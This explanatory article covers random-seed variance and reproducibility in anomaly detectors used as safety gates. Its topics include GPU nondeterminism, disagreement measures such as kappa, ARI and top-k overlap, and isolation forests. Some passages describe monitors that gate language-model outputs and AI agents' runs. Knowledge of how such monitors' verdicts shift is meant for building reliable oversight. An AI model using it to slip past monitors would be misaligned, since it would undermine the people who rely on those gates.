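# Reproducibility and Random-Seed Variance of Anomaly Detectors Used as Safety Gates

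## What a gating anomaly detector does and what can change when it is retrained

An anomaly detector is a model that learns what normal data look like and scores each new input by how unusual it is. Banks use such detectors to check card payments, and factories use them to monitor machines. A detector becomes a safety gate when its yes-or-no output determines whether something goes ahead, such as whether a chatbot's answer reaches the user or a new AI system goes into service.

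Training a detector often involves random choices, which a number called the random seed determines. Retraining the same detector with another seed may change some of its verdicts, even if the code and data stay the same. This is a problem for a gate that someone has tested and approved, because the test results are for the old copy.

### From normal data to a verdict

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Formally, it treats normal behaviour as a probability distribution, and an input is anomalous if it falls where that distribution has very low density. Nobody knows the true distribution of, for example, safe chatbot answers, so the detector has to estimate it, or a stand-in for it, from examples. These examples are mostly or only normal ones,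 because anomalies are rare, expensive to collect, and so varied that last year's attacks may look nothing like next year's.

A detector for AI agents, which are language models that call tools and act over many steps, shows how this works in practice. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, wanted to catch runs in which an agent fails without any error message. They began with successful runs only. Just before each step they recorded the agent's activations, the list of *d* numbers that the network computes internally, and took the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each number across those runs. A step in a new run, with activations *h*, then gets the score

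$$z = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\left\lVert \frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}\right\rVert_2$$

This is roughly the number of standard deviations between the step and a normal step, averaged over all *d* numbers. A run's score is the score of its highest-scoring step. The full detector can also add a score for tool errors and one for unusual text. Naagarajan and Streif set the threshold so that 10% of the successful runs scored above it, and the detector flags any new run that scores above it. They used no failed runs to fit the detector or set the threshold.

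The detector gives each input a continuous score, and a threshold converts that score into one of two verdicts. Two inputs with almost the same score get opposite verdicts if the threshold falls between them. When a retrained copy gives slightly different scores, the inputs near the threshold are the most likely to change verdict. The threshold usually moves too, because the new copy's own scores determine where it is set.

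Detectors differ mainly in how they turn normal examples into a score. Classical detectors apply a fairly simple rule to a fixed set of measurements. The isolation forest, for example, splits the data at random and scores an input as more anomalous if fewer splits separate it from the rest. Density-based detectors estimate how crowded the normal data are around an input, and distance-based detectors measure how far it is from its nearest normal neighbours. Deep detectors train a neural network on the normal data, often to compress and rebuild each input, with the error in the rebuilt version as the score. These categories overlap, since many detectors measure distances between vectors that a neural network produced.

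### Three places to put a gate

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, fitted one such mixed detector to about 40,000 safe texts and no harmful ones, then used it to check a language model's output every 20 tokens (word pieces) during generation. The gate can stop the output immediately, and the checks slowed generation by about 6% at most. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, also compare a safety score with a single threshold, but their score comes from a separate verifier model. They note that an alarm could trigger a check by a stronger verifier or a human reviewer instead of stopping the output.

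*TrajAD* (2026) describes a monitor that gates an AI agent's run by checking it periodically and letting it continue only if every step so far is valid. The detector of Naagarajan and Streif instead audits the finished run and decides whether anyone should rely on the result.

Industrial plants have used alarms of this kind for much longer. Arweiler, Jungjohann and colleagues (2025) report in *Batch Distillation Data for Developing Machine Learning Anomaly Detection Methods* that virtually all industrial process control systems include some form of anomaly detection, because an unnoticed fault can injure people or damage the environment. In these plants, the detector's output determines whether the process continues undisturbed or an operator intervenes.

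"Release" can therefore mean letting through a single output or action, which may happen many thousands of times a day, or putting a whole system into service, which happens once. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests auditors of AI agents before a run (when only the agent's declared configuration exists), during the run, and afterwards (with the complete record). A verdict on the configuration can block the agent altogether, whereas a verdict during the run may block only the next step. If retraining flips a verdict on a single output, it affects only that output, but a flipped verdict on a whole system affects everything the system goes on to do.

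### Counting the errors

Suppose that testers run a detector on 100 known anomalies and 1,000 normal inputs, and get these (invented) counts:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| True anomalies | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal inputs | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of true anomalies that the detector lets through, here 5 of 100, or 5%. The false-alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. The pair (5%, 2%) is the detector's operating point. Lowering the threshold can only add flags, so the miss rate falls, the false-alarm rate rises, or either stays the same. Different thresholds generally give different operating points, and a gate in service uses one operating point.

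Whether a 2% false-alarm rate is high depends on how many inputs the detector checks. Blakely (2026), in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget*, calculates this for a plant alarm that makes a decision every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day. A 1% false-alarm rate then produces about 29 false alarms a day, and a 0.1% rate about three. How common anomalies are matters just as much. In the table, 95 of the 115 flags are correct, but only because the testers included so many anomalies. If one input in 10,000 were anomalous, a million inputs would produce 95 correct flags and nearly 20,000 false ones at the same operating point. Naagarajan and Streif therefore recommend using their monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review.

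Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, with ties counted as half. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Naagarajan and Streif's agent detector has an AUROC of 0.787, so a failed run scores higher than a successful one in about 79 of 100 random pairs.

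The AUROC and the operating point constrain each other only loosely. The table contains 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 pairs of an anomaly and a normal input. In 95 × 980 = 93,100 of them, the detector flagged the anomaly and passed the normal input, so the anomaly must have scored higher. In 5 × 20 = 100 pairs, the normal input must have scored higher. The order of the remaining 6,800 pairs can't be determined from the counts, so the AUROC could be anything from 0.931 to 0.999. Likewise, two copies with the same AUROC can have quite different miss rates at the threshold the gate uses. Blakely calls an operating point "a configuration someone deploys", while the AUROC summarizes every threshold at once. A stable AUROC across seeds is therefore reassuring, but only limited evidence that a gate will behave the same way at its threshold.

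### The same miss rate with different misses

Even a stable operating point can hide a change. Take the detector from the table and train a second copy from the same data and code, with another seed. Number the anomalies from 1 to 100. The old copy misses numbers 1 to 5, and the new one misses numbers 6 to 10. Both have a miss rate of 5%, and a report that gave only the miss rates would show no difference between them. Yet the two copies give opposite verdicts on 10 of the 100 anomalies:

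| | New copy flags | New copy misses |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old copy flags | 90 | 5 |
| Old copy misses | 5 | 0 |

Two copies that each miss five of 100 anomalies can differ on at most ten. If they shared three of their misses, they would differ on only four anomalies, and if they missed the same five, they would not differ at all. In practice, some anomalies are hard for every copy, which lowers the number. If the misses were random and independent, the copies would share 0.25 misses on average and differ on about 9.5 anomalies. The maximum depends on how good the detector is. Two copies that each miss 40 of 100 anomalies could differ on 80 of them.

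Something similar happens with ordinary neural networks, and researchers call it churn. According to *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), two runs with the same algorithm, architecture, training data and settings usually reach similar accuracy but differ in many individual predictions. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports such differences on three standard image collections. They were more frequent among images the networks got wrong, but also occurred among images they classified correctly. These networks classify images and have no anomaly threshold, so the results make the invented example plausible but don't show how large the effect is for a detector.

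Which five anomalies a copy misses matters unless all anomalies do equal harm and nobody relies on any particular verdict. Gates rarely meet both conditions. Anomaly 7, which the old copy blocked and the new one lets through, may be a far more dangerous output than anomaly 2. Or the gate may have been approved partly because it was shown to stop a certain known attack that the new copy no longer stops. False alarms can change in the same way. Each copy flags 20 of the 1,000 normal inputs, and if those are different inputs, 40 users or processes see a change. These differences show up only when the two copies are compared input by input. The share of inputs on which they give different verdicts is their *verdict disagreement*.

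### A frozen detector and a training recipe

The comparison here is between trained copies of a detector. A frozen detector is one such copy, stored with its threshold and used unchanged. A training recipe is the code, data, settings and threshold-selection rule used to make copies. In principle, one recipe can produce a different copy for each seed.

A test of a frozen detector is evidence about that copy. Its miss rate on new anomalies remains uncertain because the testers tried only a limited number, but the random seed adds no further uncertainty while that copy stays in service. Once the owner retrains the detector, the test results describe a copy that is no longer in use. How well they predict the new copy's performance depends on how much copies trained with the same recipe tend to differ, which testers cannot estimate from one copy.

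Operators can't simply avoid retraining, because the conditions a detector works in change. When a plant switches products, what counts as normal changes too. *Product-Aware Deep Autoencoders for Robust Process Monitoring in Multi-Product Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) points out that a detector fitted to one mode of production may flag another as an anomaly. Blakely lists a related known drawback of such detectors: a model tends to perform worse on a different process, so the operator has to retrain it there and qualify it again.

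Detectors that read activations depend even more directly on the model they monitor. In Naagarajan and Streif's experiments, one language model produces 3,584 numbers per step and another produces 8,192. If a developer replaces the first model with the second, the old means and standard deviations have the wrong length.

Retraining on new data changes both the data and the random choices. Suppose an owner adds last month's normal data, trains again, and finds that eight verdicts on the old test set have changed. Either the new data or the new seed could have caused the changes. To tell which, the owner needs to train several times on the old data with different seeds and see how many verdicts change when only the random choices differ.

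When a detector will be retrained, an approver can either approve one frozen detector and require a new test of each replacement, or approve the training recipe. Approving the recipe saves time later, but it requires evidence about the detectors the recipe will produce, which means doing several training runs and analyzing the results statistically.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) provides a partial precedent for approving more than the current version of a model. It lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes along with the device. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the planned modifications and the method for developing, validating and introducing them, and assess their impact. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without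 a new submission for each one. In the December 2024 version of the guidance, the part on method covers re-training practices, data management, performance evaluation and update procedures. The precedent is partial because such a plan covers changes the manufacturer intends, unlike those that come with a new seed.

### Repeating a run and reproducing a result

A common first response to seed variation is to fix the seed, which can make a training run repeatable but does not show that its result is reproducible. A run is repeatable if the same code, data and seed give the same detector again, while a result is reproducible if new runs with fresh random choices lead to the same conclusion. An engineer who always trains with seed 7 may get identical scores every time, but seed 7 may be unusually lucky. In that case, the claim "this recipe misses about 5% of anomalies" would be wrong, because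 the recipe would usually miss more with other seeds.

Sources define repeatability, reproducibility and replicability differently, so it is worth checking what an author means. *Artifact Review and Badging*, from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists, separates the terms by who does the work and whose materials they use. A result is repeatable if researchers can reliably repeat their own computation. It is reproducible if an independent group can get the same result with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group can do so with materials it builds itself. None of these definitions mentions the seed, so an independent group could rerun the authors' code with seed 7 and meet the ACM's definition of reproducibility without learning anything about other seeds. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* announced a swap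 of "reproducibility" and "replication" in 2020, so older papers may use the two terms the other way round.

Blakely addressed both problems in the plant study. Every run had a set seed, a fixed software environment and a record of the exact code version, so it can be repeated. Blakely also ran all 11 detectors with five seeds each. Six gave the same AUROC to four decimal places with every seed, and the other five varied.

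## Sources of run-to-run variation and measures of disagreement

A seed affects a detector only through the steps that draw random numbers. Other steps can vary from run to run even when the seed is fixed.

### Where the variation enters

The table follows a detector from raw data to a verdict. A "yes" assumes that the hardware and software stay the same.

| Step | What can vary | Does a seed control it? |
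|---|---|---|
| Data split | Which inputs go into training, calibration and testing | Yes |
| Subsampling | Which training inputs the detector or one of its parts sees | Yes |
| Weight initialisation | The network's starting values | Yes |
| Data order | The order of the training batches | Usually |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network switch off at each step | Yes |
| Stopping point | Which saved state becomes the detector | Only indirectly |
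| Parallel arithmetic on GPUs | The order in which the chip adds numbers | No |
| Library versions and hardware | The algorithms, and the random numbers themselves | No |
| Inference | Small numerical differences in the score | No |

The split and the subsample determine which examples a copy learns from. An isolation forest usually builds each of its trees from a small random sample of the data. Dropout switches off random parts of a neural network during training so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one part. Many training procedures also alter the inputs at random, for example by flipping images. All these choices come from a pseudo-random number generator, so the same seed reproduces them.

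A fixed seed does not guarantee that the training data arrives in the same order on every run. Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, point out that deep-learning libraries often prepare the data in several parallel processes. These processes can finish in a different order each time, which changes the order of the batches.

Choosing when to stop training means choosing among checkpoints, the network states saved during training. The selection rule is usually deterministic, but it depends on scores that vary randomly. The choice can make a large difference. Lu and Yan (2026), in *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?*, studied 12 detectors that look for unusual graphs, such as molecules. Picking the checkpoint with the best AUROC on the labelled test set raised the mean AUROC by 5.12 points out of 100, compared with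 using the final checkpoint. About half of that gain was linked to choosing and reporting on the same graphs. Lu and Yan also note that evaluations during training can draw from the same random-number generator as the training itself, which may change later updates. An engineer who checks progress more often could therefore get a different detector from the same seed.

According to *Reproducibility* (2026), part of the documentation for the widely used deep-learning library PyTorch, identical seeds don't guarantee identical results across releases or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU. One reason, which Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain in *OPEN-1B*, is that a CPU, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU generate three different sequences of random numbers from the same seed.

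Numerical differences at inference are the only source in the table that affects a frozen detector on unchanged equipment. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) concerns image generators whose output on a GPU can depend on the batch (the inputs processed together), even when the seed is the same. It also cites earlier work in which a language model's token probabilities changed while the generated text did not. A detector's score can shift in the same way, but this can change the verdict only if the score is close to the threshold. Numerical shifts in a model also affect monitors that read its activations.

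### Why two GPU runs with one seed can differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it adds 100 and 0.4 first, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds 0.4 and 0.4 first, it gets 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101. So in floating-point arithmetic, (a + b) + c does not always equal a + (b + c).

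Real formats keep more digits, so the errors are much smaller. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) ran the same parallel sum ten times on a CPU and got five different results, which differed only from the sixteenth significant digit onwards. When they fixed the order of addition, all ten results were the same.

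A GPU divides a long sum among thousands of threads. With a common instruction called atomicAdd, the threads add their parts to a shared total one at a time, in the order they arrive. That order depends on how the chip schedules its work, not on the seed. Some libraries also time several algorithms at the start of a run and keep the fastest, so two runs with the same seed may use different algorithms.

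Training can greatly amplify a tiny difference between two runs. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained an image classifier twice with every source of randomness fixed, changing only one starting weight between runs, by the smallest amount the number format allows. After three epochs (passes through the training data), one copy had an accuracy of 41.27% and the other 30.85%. By the end of training, their accuracies were nearly equal, at 90.12% and 90.0%.

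Summers and Dinneen trained 100 copies of a network, and the only variation between them came from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural-network operations. The copies had similar accuracy, but on average, two copies gave different labels to 10.5% of the test images.

The effect isn't always so large. Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained a small network on a graph of scientific papers 1,000 times, with one GPU operation as the only source of variation. All 1,000 copies ended up with different weights, but they reached similar losses, and their outputs differed by only a few millionths on average. A difference of that size would flip a verdict only if the score were almost exactly on the threshold. They trained for ten epochs, compared with 500 in Summers and Dinneen's experiments, which may explain part of the difference. Copies with different weights may still give the same verdicts, so the verdicts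 have to be compared directly.

Engineers can't seed the nondeterminism in GPU operations, but they can often switch it off. Switching it off slowed cuDNN by about 15% in Summers and Dinneen's tests. For a graph network, it raised the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

### How much identical runs varied, and how few people repeated them

Pham and colleagues made the first systematic measurements of this kind. They trained six image-classification networks 16 times in each set-up, with the seeds free to vary and with every seed fixed. The table gives the largest accuracy gap they found between the best and worst of 16 runs, in percentage points.

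| Network | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
| LeNet1 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

The large gap for LeNet5 comes from four runs that learned almost nothing. Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to unlucky starting weights. Fixing the seeds eliminated them but made little difference for the three larger networks. A statistical test confirmed a change in variance only for LeNet5.

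Accuracy also varied much more on particular kinds of image than it did overall. Among the fixed-seed runs of WRN-28-10, the best and worst differed by 2.9 points overall, but one recognised 19 of the 21 camels in the test set and the other only eight. Camels showed the largest swing of 100 classes, each with few test images, so some of that swing would be expected by chance. Similar variation could still matter to anyone who needs to detect one particular type of anomaly.

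Pham and colleagues surveyed code contributors to public deep-learning projects, and 83.8% of the 901 respondents were unaware of or unsure about implementation-level variance between fixed-seed runs. About 5% of the people they contacted replied, so the figure may not represent the whole field. They also checked 225 conference papers that trained and evaluated deep-learning systems, and only 19.5% used repeated runs.

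Newer counts cover narrower areas and aren't directly comparable, but most studies in them still don't report repeated runs. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) found that 32 of 83 relevant studies reported some measure of spread, including spread across different portions of the data. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025), a case study on reducing false calls in manufacturing, found no results from multiple runs in the related work it discusses.

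In the most recent count, *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) read the model cards (publishers' descriptions of released models) of 198 randomly chosen fine-tuned language models. A fixed seed appeared on 110 cards, and on 92 of those it was 42, a common default. Only three cards reported more than one training run. None of 98 cards from the most downloaded models did.

### Separating the sources

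An engineer can measure how much one source contributes by varying it and keeping the others constant. Summers and Dinneen gave each source its own seed. To test weight initialisation, they trained 100 copies with different initialisation seeds, kept the seeds for data order and augmentation constant, and set cuDNN to its deterministic mode. The code needs a separate random-number generator for each source, because changing a single global seed changes all the seeded sources at once.

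Summers and Dinneen found that initialisation, data order, augmentation and cuDNN each gave a standard deviation in accuracy of 0.22 to 0.25 points. Varying all four together gave 0.26 points, although it would have given about 0.47 if they had acted independently and their variances had added up. They attribute this to training being so unstable that any disturbance, however small, produces roughly the full spread. If a detector behaves in the same way, removing one source will hardly reduce the variation while another remains.

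Varying one source at a time can also mislead when sources interact. Suppose that a recipe gives these (invented) miss rates:

| | Data order 1 | Data order 2 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Starting weights 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Starting weights 2 | 5% | 15% |

An engineer who starts in the top left corner and tests a change in order and a change in weights separately sees no effect from either. The engineer concludes that neither matters and never sees the 15%.

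Measuring one source of variation with the others fixed at a single setting can also overstate its effect. In *On Sensitivity of Learning with Limited Labelled Data*, Pecher, Srba and Bielikova (2024) gave the language model Flan-T5 a few labelled examples in its prompt and asked it to classify film reviews. With everything else fixed at one randomly chosen setting, changing the order of the examples gave a standard deviation of 3.014 points in the performance score. Varying all sources together gave only 2.244, so order seemed to matter more than everything combined. But when Pecher and colleagues tried ten orders under each of 20 settings of the other sources, the 20 standard deviations averaged 0.869. For another model, Zephyr-7B, using a single fixed setting understated the effect of the data split (0.402, against an average of 0.664).

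A crossed design runs every chosen value of one source with every chosen value of the others. It requires far more runs, 200 in this case and 1,000 for each model that Pecher and colleagues fine-tuned. Even among researchers who know about the problem, most do not study it in such detail. In *A Survey on Stability of Learning with Limited Labelled Data* (2024), the same three researchers found 415 papers that address the effects of randomness, of which 254 only acknowledge them.

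A gate's owner who wants to know how much the next copy may differ from the last can vary every source at once, as retraining would, and measure the total spread. A crossed design, which separates the sources, becomes worthwhile when the spread is too large and the owner wants to reduce it. In both cases the test inputs should stay the same. Pecher and colleagues redrew the test set along with the training set, so part of the variation they attribute to the data split may come from easier or harder tests.

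### What fixing a seed achieves

Let *m*(*s*) be the miss rate of the copy that a recipe produces with seed *s* when every other source of variation is held fixed. The seed variance is the variance of *m*(*s*) over all the seeds that someone might use. Always using seed 7 leaves this variance unchanged. A hundred training runs with seed 7 all produce the same value, *m*(7), so they provide only one observation for estimating the variance.

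Variation across seeds matters even to an owner who always uses seed 7, because there is no reason to retrain unless something else has changed. With new data, the same seed produces a different split and puts different examples in each batch. A new library version or one extra call to the random-number generator can also change the draws. There is no reason to expect a seed that gave a good result by luck to do so again after such changes.

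Choi and colleagues fine-tuned a language model 59 times to detect false answers. Most copies reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on true and false answers) of about 0.97. Twelve fell below 0.70, and several of those were close to 0.5, which is no better than guessing. If seed 42 happened to give a good copy, the publisher could report 0.97, but a customer who retrained the detector on other data could easily get a bad copy.

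Fixed seeds still help engineers find bugs, and experiments that vary one source depend on them. Exact repetition can also let auditors check that a published model came from the declared data and code, although this check covers only a single run. Donaghy and colleagues trained a language model so that anyone can replay a training step on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit. They fixed the order of every sum and used a generator that gives the same random numbers on every chip. Training cost about five times as much as with optimized standard software.

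### Measuring disagreement between two copies

Let two trained copies, A and B, judge the same *n* inputs, each with its own threshold. Every input falls into one of four cells:

| | B flags | B passes |
|---|---:|---:|
| A flags | *a* | *b* |
| A passes | *c* | *d* |

The verdict disagreement is then (*b* + *c*)/*n*. It is easy to understand, but two copies that flag very little will agree on most inputs even if they flag at random. Chance-corrected agreement allows for this. The usual version, Cohen's kappa, is

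$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, (*a* + *d*)/*n*, and *p*ₑ is the agreement one would expect if each copy kept its flag rate but placed its flags independently of the other. Identical verdicts give a kappa of 1, and agreement at the level of chance gives 0.

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) comes from cluster analysis and compares how two runs group the inputs. For each pair of inputs, a run either puts them together (it flags both or passes both) or apart. Let *N*₁₁ be the number of pairs that both runs put together, *N*₀₀ the number that both put apart, and *N*₀₁ and *N*₁₀ the numbers that only the first or only the second run puts together. Then

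$$\text{ARI}=\frac{2(N_{00}N_{11}-N_{01}N_{10})}{(N_{00}+N_{01})(N_{01}+N_{11})+(N_{00}+N_{10})(N_{10}+N_{11})}$$

Ahmed and Neamtiu (2022), in *Anomalous Anomaly Detection*, use a four-point example to show why such a measure is needed. A 1 stands for an anomaly or a flag:

| Input | Truth | Run x | Run y |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

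Each run classifies three of the four inputs correctly, so its accuracy is 75%. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is 1/2 and its recall (the share of anomalies caught) is 1. The F1 score, which combines the two, is 2 × ½ × 1 / (½ + 1) = 0.67. The runs therefore have the same accuracy and F1 score, even though they disagree on inputs 2 and 3.

The four inputs form six pairs. No pair is together in both runs, so *N*₁₁ = 0. Pairs 1–4 and 2–3 are apart in both, so *N*₀₀ = 2. Only run x puts pairs 1–3 and 2–4 together, and only run y puts pairs 1–2 and 3–4 together, so *N*₀₁ = *N*₁₀ = 2. The ARI is therefore 2(0 − 4)/(4 × 2 + 4 × 2) = −8/16 = −0.5.

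The documentation for scikit-learn's *adjusted_rand_score*, a common implementation, lists −0.5 as the index's lowest possible value. The runs' disagreement is less severe than this suggests. They agree on half the inputs, exactly as expected by chance at their flag rates, so kappa is 0, and both catch the only anomaly.

The ARI has a more serious drawback for verdicts, because it ignores which group is which. Under Ahmed and Neamtiu's own formula, two runs get an ARI of +1 when one flags exactly what the other passes, although they describe −1 as completely opposite assignment. Kappa would be negative in that case, which makes it the safer choice for a gate. The ARI still works as a check for any change. Ahmed and Neamtiu ran each detector 30 times and called it nondeterministic on a dataset if any two runs had an ARI below 1. Isolation forests in two of three toolkits failed this test on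 almost every dataset.

Verdicts depend on the threshold, so it also helps to compare the scores. Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, measures how similarly two copies order the inputs. If no scores are tied and *dᵢ* is the difference between the two ranks of input *i*, then

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Most of the inputs in that ordering are normal, and they may all score far below the threshold. Suppose two copies rank 1,000 inputs identically, except that the inputs ranked 1 to 10 by one copy are ranked 11 to 20 by the other, and vice versa. Twenty inputs then differ by ten places each, so ρ = 1 − 12,000/999,999,000, or about 0.99999. But reviewers who look only at the ten highest scores would see entirely different inputs depending on which copy they used.

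The top-*k* overlap detects this. It is the number of inputs that both copies rank among their *k* highest scores, divided by *k*, and here it is zero. A sensible *k* is the number of inputs that the gate would flag or that reviewers have time to examine. Some authors divide by the number of inputs on either list instead, so two top-ten lists that share eight inputs score 8/10 by one definition and 8/12 by the other. A report should state which definition it uses.

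### When anomalies are rare

Suppose two copies of a gate receive the same 10,000 inputs, ten of which are anomalies. Each copy catches a different five of the anomalies. Each also flags 100 normal inputs, 80 of which are the same for both copies.

| Inputs | Number | Copies disagree on | Disagreement |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anomalies | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Normal inputs | 9,990 | 40 | 0.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 50 | 0.5% |

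The copies agree on 99.5% of all inputs but disagree on every anomaly. High overall agreement was almost guaranteed because each copy flags only 105 of the 10,000 inputs, so they can differ on at most 210 and must agree on at least 97.9%.

Correcting for chance is of limited help. The expected agreement is 0.0105² + 0.9895² ≈ 0.979, which gives a kappa of about 0.76, a value many readers would call good. Kappa is high because most of the flags are false alarms and the copies share most of them. A single measure over all inputs therefore cannot be relied on to reveal a problem with the few inputs that matter most.

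A stability report should therefore give disagreement on known anomalies and on normal inputs separately, with the counts. If the anomalies fall into distinct types, the report should list each type separately, as the camel example suggests.

A third figure should measure disagreement on inputs near the threshold. Copies of the detector may use different score scales, so "near" is easier to define by rank. If the gate flags the top 1% of inputs, the band could run from the top 0.5% to the top 2%, based on each input's average rank across the copies. The testers should choose the band before they look at the disagreements. Some disagreements inside the band are unavoidable, because small changes in score are enough to cause them. A large number outside it is more worrying, because it means the copies rank the same inputs very differently.

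With more than two copies, testers can average the disagreement over all pairs (435 pairs for thirty copies) and also report the worst pair. Recording the share *p* of copies that flag each input is just as useful. Two copies drawn at random disagree on that input with a probability of about 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 50% if half the copies flag it and 18% if nine in ten do. (Verdict instability is a different quantity, the standard deviation of an input's score when the reference set is redrawn.) From a list of anomalies with their values of *p*, the owner can see which ones the recipe catches reliably and which ones it catches only with some seeds.

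## Isolation forests and other classical detectors

Many classical detectors train in seconds, so anyone can retrain one many times and count the verdicts that change. This section starts with the isolation forest because it is widely used and random by design.

### How an isolation forest scores an input

Liu, Ting and Zhou (2008), in *Isolation Forest*, proposed scoring inputs by how few random splits isolate them, instead of building a profile of normal data. Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, set out the standard procedure, which builds each tree in four steps:

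1. Draw a random subsample of ψ inputs, usually 256, from the reference set.
2. Pick one feature (one of the measured quantities) at random.
3. Pick a random split point between that feature's smallest and largest values, and divide the inputs into those below it and those above it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on each part until every input is alone or the tree reaches its depth limit, which is eight splits for 256 inputs.

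To score a new input *x*, the detector follows it down each tree and counts the splits on the way. This is the path length. If the path ends in a group of several training inputs, the detector adds the average number of further splits that a group of that size would need. It then averages the path lengths over all *t* trees to get *h̄*(*x*), and the score is

$$s(x)=2^{-\bar h(x)/c(\psi)},\qquad c(\psi)=2H_{\psi-1}-\frac{2(\psi-1)}{\psi}$$

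where *H*ₘ = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m*. The constant *c*(ψ) is the path length to expect for a typical input, about 10.2 for 256 inputs. An input with exactly that path length scores 0.5, and one that needs only five splits scores about 0.71.

Suppose three inputs have a single feature, with values 0, 1 and 10. The first split falls between 0 and 10. With probability 0.9 it falls above 1 and isolates the 10. Otherwise the 10 needs a second split, so its expected path length is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The 0 needs 1.9 splits on average, and the 1 always needs two. Since *c*(3) is 1.67, the expected path lengths give scores of about 0.63 for the 10, 0.45 for the 0 and 0.44 for the 1.

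### Why four times as many trees halve the random error

In a single tree, the path length of the 10 is either 1 or 2, with a standard deviation of √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3. The forest builds its trees independently, so averaging over *t* trees divides the standard deviation by √*t*, giving 0.03 with 100 trees and 0.015 with 400. Reducing the standard deviation tenfold takes 100 times as many trees.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, prove a bound with the same rate. If *M* trees are each grown on all *n* inputs, the probability that the average path length is off by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2ε²*M*/*n*²). This bound is far too loose to estimate the actual error. For 100 trees, 256 inputs and an error of one split, it is 1.99, which is uninformative because a probability cannot exceed 1.

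Cortes (2021), in *Isolation forests*, found that with 100 trees on a dataset of handwritten digits, the standard error was about 1.5% of the path length on average. For an input that scores 0.5, the resulting error in the score is about 0.005. This is harmless unless many inputs score within a few thousandths of the threshold.

Sometimes the effect is much larger. In *Real-bogus scores for active anomaly detection* (2024), astronomers ran a forest of 100 trees with three different seeds and inspected the 100 highest-scoring objects from each run by hand. They found 11 artefacts (false detections) in the first list, 48 in the second and 22 in the third. The first two lists can share at most 11 artefacts and 52 other objects, so at least 37 of the 100 objects in each list were missing from the other.

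### Which other classical detectors vary

*Robust covariance* assumes that normal data form a single elliptical cloud, and flags inputs far from its centre. Anomalies in the reference set would stretch the ellipse, so the method looks for the most compact subset that contains, for example, half of the inputs, and fits the ellipse to that. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the usual algorithm starts from many small random ones. It fits an ellipse to each, keeps the inputs closest to the centre, refits, and repeats until the subset stops changing. Different starts can end in different subsets, and the algorithm keeps the most compact one it finds. Another seed may therefore produce a different ellipse and different verdicts, especially if several subsets are almost equally compact.

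A *one-class support vector machine* (SVM) draws a boundary around most of the reference set, using a function called a kernel to measure how similar two inputs are. Finding the boundary is a convex optimization problem, so a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally optimal. An exact solver needs no random numbers and gives the same boundary every time. But the boundary depends on the seed in implementations that save time by approximating the kernel with randomly drawn features, or that set the kernel's scale from a random subsample.

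Szalai and Horváth compared many classical detectors on ADBench, a standard collection of labelled datasets, using ten seeds for each. The table shows some of their results on the smaller datasets. The last column is the standard deviation of the AUROC across seeds, divided by the mean AUROC.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Relative spread |
|---|---:|---:|
| Isolation forest | 0.756 | 2.2% |
| RIFT, exact version | 0.753 | 0 |
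| RIFT, ensemble version | 0.752 | 0.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.748 | 0 |
| CBLOF (clusters the data first) | 0.746 | 3.8% |
| One-class SVM | 0.734 | 0 |
| LODA (random projections) | 0.685 | 8.9% |

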